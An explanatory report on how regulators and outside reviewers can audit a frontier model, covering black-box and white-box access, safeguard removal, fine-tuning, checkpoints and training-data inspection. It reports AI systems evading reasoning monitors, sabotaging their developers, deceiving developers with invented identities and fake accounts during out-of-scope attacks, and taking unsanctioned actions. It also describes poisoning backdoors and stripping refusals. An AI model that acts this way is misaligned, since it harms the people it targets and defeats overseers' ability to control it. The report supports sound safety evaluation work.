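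One remedy is to make the tests more realistic, which requires material from the developer. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor real system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message), tool definitions and codebases. The average score for how hard the tests were to tell from real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, which still leaves many differences a model could notice. The rate at which models cheated on the tasks did not change significantly.

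The other remedy requires access to the model's internals. Researchers look for a direction in the activations that corresponds to recognising a test, suppress it (a technique called steering) and run the test again. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) cites an Anthropic report in which Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests, the only result a reviewer limited to queries would have seen. When researchers suppressed the model's awareness of the test, the rate of misaligned behaviour reached 8% in one trial.

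That 8% is hard to interpret, though. Steering can push a model into internal states that no prompt would produce, and the same paper shows that controlling a model's behaviour from the inside doesn't mean a user could get the same behaviour with a prompt. Probes for evaluation awareness may also respond to a prompt's format rather than to anything the model has recognised. Some models can also detect that they are being steered, and *Steering Awareness* (2025) points out that evaluators can remove telltale cues from a prompt more easily than they can hide a change to the activations from the model. A rise like the one Anthropic found is a good reason to investigate further, but it isn't an estimate of how often the model will misbehave in use.

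### Reading the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, is a form of grey-box access that takes no special skill to use. A person can read it, or a second model can monitor it for problems.

An experiment at Anthropic shows why reviewers want access to a model's reasoning. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work. In one test, a supposed employee cited an emergency code to pressure the model into releasing another AI system without permission. The model looked up the code, found that it did not exist and correctly refused. But in its reasoning it had written that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic and that the situation might be a test. A reviewer who saw only the refusal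 would have marked the model as safe.

Reasoning text is useful only as long as it reflects what the model is doing. According to Gizmodo, researchers including several from OpenAI described it in a 2025 paper as valuable but "fragile". In September 2026, OpenAI reported in the documentation for its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, that the model shows a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier ones, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability is the extent to which the reasoning text contains incriminating information when the model misbehaves. *Astra is hard to monitor* explains that OpenAI measured it both in ordinary conditions and when testers encouraged the model to evade the monitor.

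OpenAI concluded that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but noted that the evidence came largely from tests in which staff had told the model to do so. The company had seen no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and it found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. These are the company's own measurements, and an outside reviewer would need the raw reasoning text to repeat them.

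The trend toward less readable reasoning may continue for reasons unrelated to concealment. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work before it writes anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. If reasoning text becomes unreadable, reviewers will have to get the same information from activations, which are much harder to interpret.

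### The case for relying on queries

Developers have long argued that reviewers don't need access to a system's internals. In 2021, while lobbying over the European Union's draft AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It has more support now than it did in 2021.

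In one test, a human auditor received reports on Treutlein and colleagues' three saboteurs and two harmless models. An automated tester had produced the reports from about 2,100 conversations with each model. The auditor classified all five correctly within two hours, without examining activations. The tester's summaries and scores alone identified only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging obscured the incriminating conversations. The auditor found the other two by reading the most suspicious transcripts. These models had not been trained in concealment, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would work on a model that hides its sabotage.

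Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested auditing by query on much simpler models, which predict how stroke patients will fare. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models and mixed these with 8 sound ones. GPT-6 Astra, acting as the auditor, could only request predictions, yet it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Its written descriptions of two of the sound models accounted for 94.7% of the variation in their outputs. When it also had their weights, the figure was 95.1%. Of the 1,089 problems it reported that the researchers could check, 60% failed the check they had set in advance, although most of those were real but small irregularities. An auditor can systematically vary the 25 inputs that each of these models takes, but cannot do the same with every prompt Heron might receive.

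The tools for reading internals are also immature. Sheshadri and colleagues found the tools' raw output too long and noisy for an agent to use, and had to build several stages of filtering. When they steered models towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they did not have, which sent the agent after false leads. Cywiński and colleagues corrected an earlier draft of their study after realising that a quirk of the training data had made white-box tools look unrealistically effective on one of their models. A regulator examining someone else's model should be cautious, since these tools can mislead even specialists studying models they built themselves.

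Weights are also hard to use. A frontier model runs only on large amounts of specialised hardware, and retraining one takes code and settings that the developer's engineers may have spent months refining. A regulator that received Heron's weights on a disk, with no engineers and no computing power, would learn nothing from them, while a skilled tester would learn a good deal by querying the model through a chat window.

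These arguments are a good reason not to assume that weights are better than queries, but they don't show that queries are enough for a safety case. The black-box successes mostly involve behaviour that appears fairly often, in models that either weren't hiding it or revealed it when given the right prompt. Heron's developer is making a claim about rare events and determined attackers, where queries are weakest. The comparisons may also soon be out of date. The agent in Sheshadri and colleagues' study ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and they expect more capable agents to get more out of the same tools.

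For Heron, a sensible reviewer would start with the best black-box access available, because it takes few resources and reveals a lot. This access would let them write the start of Heron's answers, set its system prompt, switch off the filters and read its reasoning in full. They would then use the internals for questions that Heron's answers can't settle, starting with whether Heron recognises when it is being tested.

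## Why would a reviewer ask for a model without its safeguards, or for the right to retrain it?

A released model may fail a test of dangerous abilities because it lacks them or because its safeguards stopped it, and the score looks the same either way. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI was about to publish. On a set of written questions about creating biological threats, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer. After researchers at OpenAI trained away the refusals and gave the model extra training in biology, it beat the human expert baseline of about 20%.

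Heron's developer could present a zero like that as evidence of safety. Heron's customers get useful forbidden help only if a request gets past the safeguards and Heron then answers it well. Suppose a capable model's safeguards let through one forbidden request in 1,000, and the model answers 80% of those well. It gives useful help in 0.08% of cases. A much weaker model whose safeguards let through 80% of requests, but which answers only one in 1,000 of those well, also scores 0.08%. If someone publishes a trick that completely defeats both models' safeguards, the capable model gives useful help 80% of the time and the weak one 0.1%. A reviewer can't tell which model Heron resembles without testing its ability and its safeguards separately.

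### Switching the safeguards off

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes three safeguards: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that look for dangerous use, and a later search for misuse that got through. The classifiers run alongside the model, so a developer can switch them off for one reviewer. The refusals are in the weights, so removing them takes a different version of the model, the helpful-only one. A reviewer who tests the ordinary weights with the classifiers switched off may still underestimate what the model can do. How much this matters depends on the subject. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss refused their questions about biological threats but never refused their hacking tests.

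To check the claim about safeguards, by contrast, a reviewer needs the system with all its protections switched on. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models by agreement, worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system was built, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. The team then combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. The team would probably have missed this attack if it had tested each protection alone.

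The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has developers' classifiers disabled so that it can measure a model's abilities. It tested GPT-6 Astra this way in a simulation before OpenAI released the model. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, the model occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

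This test showed what Astra tends to do as well as what it can do. OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block such attacks, so testing Astra with them on might have shown only that the safeguards work. The result also complicates OpenAI's claim that Astra breaks restrictions less often than Sol. The company reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both findings can be right, because a model has far fewer opportunities to attack in ordinary coding work than in a hacking test. AISI's main reservation was that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

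In December 2026 AISI published results from tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with modern defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. OpenAI had already rated both Astra models "Critical", the highest cyber risk level in its own framework, and the results supported that rating. AISI could hardly have checked the rating on a version that blocked advanced hacking requests.

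The network was in some ways easier to attack than a real one. It had no security team to respond to an intrusion, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems from the start, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, the kind of question Heron's safety case raises about novices.

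### The right to retrain

AISI stressed that the Zero Energy results show only the minimum these models can do, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Every capability test has this limit. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success proves an ability is present, so tests establish a lower bound. A failure proves much less, because the model may know the relevant facts without having learned to apply them to the task.

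Fine-tuning makes that explanation less likely. The reviewer trains the model a little further on examples of the task, or rewards it for good attempts, and then tests it on new questions. Fine-tuning costs far less than building a model, so the test also gives a realistic picture of what an attacker with the weights could do. If Heron still fails after a skilled and well-funded attempt, it probably lacks the ability. This method estimates Heron's maximum ability better than an ordinary test does, though someone with better data or more money might still get further.

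Wallace and colleagues based their study on a hypothetical attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To remove the model's refusals, the researchers rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general ability.

For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to search the web as it reasoned and gave it questions from public and internal datasets. In early experiments, it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had o3, another OpenAI model, insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For hacking, they used 264 puzzles from security competitions and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

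The retrained model's biology scores rose substantially on many tests, mostly because it no longer refused and could search the web. It still fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. It beat o3 by a single point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. OpenAI had judged o3 below the "High" risk level in its framework. Retraining made no clear difference in hacking. None of the models, including o3, got through any of the study's simulated networks without hints. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

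The biology result gives a reviewer with little time a reason to ask for a helpful-only version before asking to retrain the model, since removing refusals accounted for much of the gain. But gpt-oss had undergone extensive reinforcement learning before the study, and the researchers did not expect a dramatic change from more training. A model with less reinforcement learning might gain more from retraining.

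Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may have underestimated the danger. Their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and they did not retrain the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. But they also did not retrain the rival open models they used for comparison, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it was.

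Another problem is judging a model by how much it adds to what is already available. A model that adds little can look acceptable, but the researchers themselves warn that a series of such releases could gradually reach a dangerous level. OpenAI also chose most of the tests and ran the retraining for its own release decision, but it brought in SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, for four more tests. On average, the retrained model performed about as well as o3 on those four.

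Retraining can also test the company's claim about Heron's training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models worked as a safeguard but might not withstand fine-tuning. If a modest amount of retraining gives Heron the knowledge that the company says it filtered out, the filtering offers little protection once someone has the weights, or if the company sells fine-tuning as a service.

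The reviewer can do all of this without holding the weights. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer can offer some grey-box and white-box tools through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers. They class fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access and reserve "white-box" for deeper control, such as rewriting the formula that determines how training changes the weights. An agreement should therefore list fine-tuning by name and set how much of it the reviewer may do.

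### Comparing checkpoints

Checkpoints let a reviewer find out when a behaviour appeared. Suppose Heron's June checkpoint explains a dangerous laboratory step and the April one doesn't. The reviewer can ask what the company did in between, which might have been a new batch of data or a round of training on chemistry problems. With only the finished model, the reviewer would have to consider all of its training.

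AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the same simulated attack, The Last Ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes it as a 32-step break-in to a company network. The earlier checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and the later one in 6 of 10 in May. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, a secondary account, treats its figures as provisional.

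The success rate doubled, but ten attempts with each checkpoint are too few to show that the model had improved. If the two checkpoints were equally able and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, the later checkpoint would account for six or more of those successes by chance about 18% of the time. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, a reviewer would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The computing allowance also has to stay the same, because AISI has found that raising it changes how capable a model appears.

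Reviewers can also use checkpoints to establish whether the company is selling the version they tested. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly in the last weeks before release. Even in OpenAI's own study, Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss and noted that their numbers were not exactly comparable with those for the released version.

A reviewer can check whether two copies of the weights file are identical by comparing their digital fingerprints, which change if even one weight changes. But a fingerprint can't distinguish a harmless correction from a dangerous change, so if the fingerprints differ, the reviewer should repeat the most important tests on the released version.

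### What the EU Code of Practice promises

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its Safety and Security Chapter agree to have qualified outside evaluators assess their most advanced models. A company is exempt if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

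The evaluators must get "adequate access". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which summarises the Code, gives activations, gradients, logits (the raw scores a model assigns to each possible next word) and chains of thought as examples. It also lists the "model version(s) with the fewest safety mitigations". That wording covers a helpful-only Heron if one exists. If the company never made one, it could offer a version that still refuses requests, because "fewest" is relative.

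The Code also covers how hard testers must try to bring out a model's abilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), their methods, such as fine-tuning, must match the capabilities of the people who might misuse the model. If Heron's likely misusers could retrain it, testing it without retraining would fall short of that standard.

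Companies that sign also have to run lighter tests throughout development. Under the chapter's text, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they may base the trigger points for these tests on time, stage of development or training computation, among other things. An outside evaluator could ask for the results and the matching checkpoints.

Charnock and colleagues say the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but they complain that it doesn't specify what appropriate access means in practice. They suggest full white-box access for models whose capabilities have jumped sharply and for cases where the release decision depends on the test. They say minor updates might need only black-box access.

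### The danger of testing an unprotected model

A model without safeguards can do harm even if nobody steals it. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack, and that leaked test records could show others how to get round the safeguards. Testing can also risk unintended harm. In July 2026, some AI agents that AISI was testing with internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, though AISI's *Incident Report* found no resulting real-world harm.

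Isolating the model reduces this danger. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access in a test, and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran the Zero Energy tests without internet access. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted network and tool access for its own work on Astra and required isolated test environments.

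But AISI had allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it, so a sealed test may underestimate what a model can do. A sealed test may also be easier for the model to recognise as a test. Isolation also depends on people setting it up correctly. The router error in Zero Energy was inside the simulation, but staff could make a similar mistake at the simulation's boundary.

Reviewers can also limit the danger by asking for riskier versions only when safer ones don't settle the question. A reviewer of Heron might start with the released product, then have the filters switched off, and then move to the helpful-only version. If that version guides a novice through the critical step, the ability claim is false and nobody needs to retrain the model. Otherwise, retraining is worth considering.

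The company can tighten its controls at each stage. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to what each person's work requires, and a log of every action. But staged access takes time, and a reviewer who has less than a week with the model will probably have to choose one version.

The company can retrain the model to the reviewer's specification. The reviewer supplies the examples, sets the computing budget and decides when training should stop. The company's engineers retrain the model, let the reviewer test it and then delete the retrained version. The retrained weights stay on the company's servers, and the reviewer benefits from software and experience that few outsiders have. Wallace and colleagues used the same training system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models, and they did not publish the retrained weights.

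This arrangement is weak because the company has little reason to make its own model look dangerous. The reviewer should therefore keep the final test questions secret and ask for the complete training logs. The reviewer could also have the engineers use the same method to teach Heron a harmless skill of similar difficulty. If Heron doesn't learn that either, its failure on the dangerous task may only mean that the retraining was poor.

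## What can be established by inspecting trillions of words of training data?

Nobody can read all of a frontier model's training data. Suppose Heron's developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year covers 30 million words a year and would need about 375,000 years to finish. A regulator with 100 full-time readers would need about 3,750 years.

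Reviewers cannot read trillions of words, so they have to search the data by machine or read a small part of it. Either method can reveal a good deal, but it is much easier to show that something is in the data than that it is not.

### Four ways to look

The fastest method is exact search, which finds every place where a given phrase occurs but needs an index. A search engine called infini-gram builds one by treating every position in the data as the start of a passage and sorting the passages into dictionary order. Passages that begin with the same phrase are then next to each other, and the software finds them by repeatedly halving the range it searches, about 44 times for 15 trillion tokens.

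*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses such an index to trace a model's answers back to its training data. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the data, keeps the most unusual ones and shows up to ten documents for each. It covers all 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) used to train one open model, and takes about 4.5 seconds per answer.

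Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. Exact search also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable, but did much worse than a rival method on passages longer than 15 tokens. Exact search would probably miss a paraphrased laboratory protocol for the same reason.

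Duplicate detection handles small changes in text better. The software breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words, reduces them to a compact fingerprint and groups documents whose fingerprints mostly match. Developers use it to avoid training on the same page many times. A reviewer who has one dangerous paper can use it to look for reformatted copies that the company's filter missed.

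A classifier, a small model trained to sort documents into categories, can find hazardous material that the reviewer has no copy of. But at this scale even rare mistakes add up. Suppose Heron's data contain five billion documents, of which 5,000 are hazardous. A classifier that catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will flag 4,750 hazardous documents and about five million harmless ones. At an average of nine minutes per document, one reviewer working full time would need about 375 years to read them all.

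The last method is to read documents picked at random. The rule of three applies here as it does to test conversations. If a fraction p of the documents is hazardous, a reviewer has to read about 3/p documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If one document in 1,000 is hazardous, that is about 3,000 documents, which one person can read in about three months. If one in a million is hazardous, it is about three million documents.

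### 250 poisoned documents

An attacker can exploit this limit by planting documents on the public web, where developers collect much of their data. This attack, called data poisoning, may aim to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary tests can miss it.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many documents an attacker needs to poison a model. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. If the attack worked, the model wrote normally until the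 trigger appeared and then produced gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest models' training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

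If 250 documents were enough to poison Heron, they would be one in 20 million of its five billion documents. To have a 95% chance of finding even one, a reviewer would have to read about 60 million randomly chosen documents, which is 4,500 years of work. The reviewer would have to sample about 1.2% of the set however the documents were counted.

The number may not apply to Heron. The largest model in the study was far smaller than a frontier model, and making a model write gibberish is a simple goal. In a related experiment, further training on clean data weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. But when Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data so that a trigger would make a model comply with harmful requests, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data.

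A scan for unreadable text would probably have caught the gibberish documents, and a reviewer who knew the trigger could have found them with one exact search. But an attacker with a different aim could write documents that look ordinary and would keep the trigger secret.

### Which safety claims the data can support

Heron's developer says it removed dangerous biology from the training data. The best evidence that this can work comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They listed key terms from about 24,000 papers on hazardous biology, then searched the training data for documents that contained at least two of them. The strictest version of their filter removed all of these documents, 8.42% of the pre-training set. A less strict version passed some of them to a classifier and kept those it classified as harmless.

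The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dual-use biology, with no observed loss in other subjects. They also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models protected by other methods could withstand.

A reviewer can check a filter like this without reading the whole set. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips, less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, so the reviewer could run it again on Heron's data. They could then read a sample of the documents that contain listed terms but were kept by the classifier. If nearly all the hazardous documents contain such terms, the reviewer would have to read only about one-twelfth as much as if they sampled from the whole set.

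The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood retraining combined with supplied documents. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, chosen as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, so a low score may not mean Heron would be useless in a laboratory.

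A reviewer can also check whether test questions leaked into the training data by searching for exact copies, then for near-duplicates. Heron will look more dangerous than it is if it has memorised answers to questions about pathogens, and safer than it is if it has memorised the prompts used to test its refusals. Looking safer is the worse mistake. A person still has to interpret a match. Liu and colleagues found one step of a model's correct answer to a mathematics competition problem word for word in its later training data, but the step was a standard calculation that could have come from many other problems.

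Claims about provenance, meaning where each document came from and on what terms, depend on records made when the company collected the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites an earlier audit that found licensing and attribution problems across widely used datasets. If the company never recorded a source, a reviewer may not be able to identify it from the text.

### Later training and innocent-looking data

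The data used after pre-training are small enough to examine closely. The open model that Liu and colleagues traced had 4.6 trillion tokens of pre-training data but only 1.6 billion tokens of post-training data, which 40 people could read in a year. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments with secretly loyal models, a review of the training data revealed the cause, which questioning the models had not.

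But reading even a small dataset may not reveal what a model will learn from it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a properly formatted number and trained another model, the student, on the rest. A human reader would have found nothing about cats in that data, but when asked for its favourite animal, the student often said cats.

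*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) argues that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their experiments on small open models, the effect depended on the size of the add-on and disappeared when the researchers retrained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 12.9% when the prompt was blank. Without any such training, the figure was 8.9%.

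This makes subliminal learning an unlikely way for dangerous traits to enter a model during pre-training, but it remains possible in fine-tuning. The original study found the effect reliably in OpenAI models fine-tuned through the company's service, and Nief and colleagues could not examine those models because OpenAI doesn't publish how the service works. A reviewer should therefore ask which model generated any synthetic data, and test that model too.

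In reinforcement learning there may be no fixed dataset. The developer gives the model tasks, often inside a simulated computer system called an environment, and the model learns from its own attempts, with a scorer rewarding the good ones. A reviewer would need the tasks, the scorer's code and a sample of the attempts that earned high rewards. The scorer deserves particular attention because the model may learn to exploit a flaw in it, and that flaw won't appear in any document the company collected.

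### What China, the EU and California require

China has the most detailed rules for sampling training data. The current version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers generative AI services that can shape public opinion. A company must sample each source before and after collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".

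An appendix to the Chinese standard sets out how to assess the filtered data. Assessors manually review at least 4,000 random items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must pass. They also check at least 10% of the data with keywords or classifiers, and 98% must pass. For material the company gathered itself, they check at least 1,000 items for records of when and where it came from. These are reference methods. An editorial note to the English translation expresses doubt that China can enforce the stricter parts of the standard.

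A sample of 4,000 can estimate a pass rate of 96% to within about 0.6 percentage points, but that pass rate would allow 200 million bad documents in a set of five billion. Even if all 4,000 items passed, by the rule of three the set could still contain 3.75 million bad documents. The standard's list of risks includes subversion, discrimination and breaches of copyright and privacy, but not knowledge of biological weapons. Under the standard, companies are also to inspect models regularly for backdoors, though sampling on this scale would almost never find poisoned documents.

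The European Union relies mainly on disclosure. Since August 2025, companies that sell general-purpose models there have had to publish a summary of their training data, and separate powers let the European Commission demand more. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training. It calls for a list of the top 10% of scraped internet domains, ranked by how much content the company took from each, and the names of any models that generated synthetic data. Companies give the total size of the data only as one of three very broad ranges and don't have to reveal the exact mix.

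The EU's AI Office may check whether a company filled in the template for the public summary of training content correctly, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission says the office will not check whether a company used particular works. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five published summaries by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major developer. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, but companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market when the duty began.

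California's AB 2013 similarly requires developers to publish high-level summaries with 12 categories of information for systems released since January 2022, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) lists some of these categories, including the data's sources, the collection dates and whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material.

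Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law three days before it took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). In March 2026, a judge refused to suspend the law during the case because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI appealed, and in July California's attorney general told the appeals court that the law regulates only commercial speech (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026).

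Neither summary would help much with Heron. It could name a website that publishes virology papers without revealing whether the company's filter removed them.

### How newspapers inspected OpenAI's data

Private plaintiffs have obtained much deeper access. The New York Times and other newspapers sued OpenAI for training on their articles, and in October 2024 the court approved data inspection rules that the parties had negotiated. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024) allows the newspapers' lawyers and experts to inspect the data at OpenAI's offices or another secure place that the company chooses, using a secured laptop connected to a computer that holds the data. It also requires OpenAI to supply a guide to the files and adequate search tools.

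With seven days' notice, the inspectors can also ask OpenAI to install their own software, and OpenAI can't unreasonably refuse. With notice, they can run searches around the clock for several days. They may not bring phones or copy any training data into their notes, but they may record file names and statistics such as the number of matches. If they want a printout for court, they mark the passage, and OpenAI has seven business days to provide it or object. OpenAI may watch them only from outside the room and only to prevent copying. The *Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) for Microsoft's data, also in the court file, likewise provides a secure room and a secured laptop.

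A safety reviewer could use almost the same rules, but the search would be harder. The newspapers can look for exact matches to their own articles. Heron's reviewer may not know what the dangerous documents look like, and would need enough computing power to run classifiers over the data.

The reviewer would also face objections about privacy and copyright. Training data can include personal details and, if the company trains on customers' conversations, private messages. In the same litigation, OpenAI objected in a court filing, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), to an order to preserve all its output logs, saying that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. That dispute was about ChatGPT conversations, not training data, but a regulator that wanted to read conversations used for training could expect the same objection.

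A developer may fear that a safety inspection will produce evidence for its opponents in copyright lawsuits. A rule that the reviewer may use the findings only for safety would help, although copyright holders might reasonably object to a regulator staying silent about infringement. Liu and colleagues note that their search tool makes copyrighted, personal and toxic material easier to find. Heron's most sensitive file might be the record of what the filter rejected, since it is a ready-made collection of dangerous papers.

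### Is this the data the company used?

The court's rules require OpenAI to produce the data as it keeps them in the ordinary course of business, but include no technical test of whether the dataset is complete. Heron's developer could have trained on one dataset and shown the reviewer a different, clean one. It could even have trained on both, starting with the one it wants to hide.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes one way to check whether a model was trained on the data its developer reports. The developer saves checkpoints during training and records which data it used between each pair of consecutive checkpoints. The reviewer repeats the training for some of these intervals and sees whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. The reviewer also has to confirm that the first checkpoint was untrained. Repeating every interval would mean training the whole model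 again, and companies may not want to reveal their checkpoints. Someone could also forge the record. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that a successful forgery would make it seem that a model both was and was not trained on the same examples.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed checks that need less computation. In one, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number from which the training software generates its random choices, so that it can't pick one later to fit a false record. Another relies on the fact that a model is briefly better at predicting text it has just seen. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the documents listed in the record, the record is suspect. These checks caught every known attack on the earlier method.

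They are less useful for proving that certain documents were absent, as Heron's developer claims. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as unsolved the problem of proving that a developer did not use particular data. It adds that Choi and colleagues' protocol doesn't work when the data are not fully known before training, as in reinforcement learning.

Regulators can use records of computing use to detect a large omission from the training data they are shown, because the computation needed for pre-training rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. A hidden dataset as large as the disclosed one would roughly double the computation. But 5,000 hidden dangerous papers of 10,000 tokens each would add only about 0.0003%, far too little to notice.

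Cryptography may eventually do better. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system in which a developer commits to its data and weights, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and then answers an auditor's questions about both without handing either over. According to the survey, work on such proofs of training is only beginning to produce formal definitions and prototypes.

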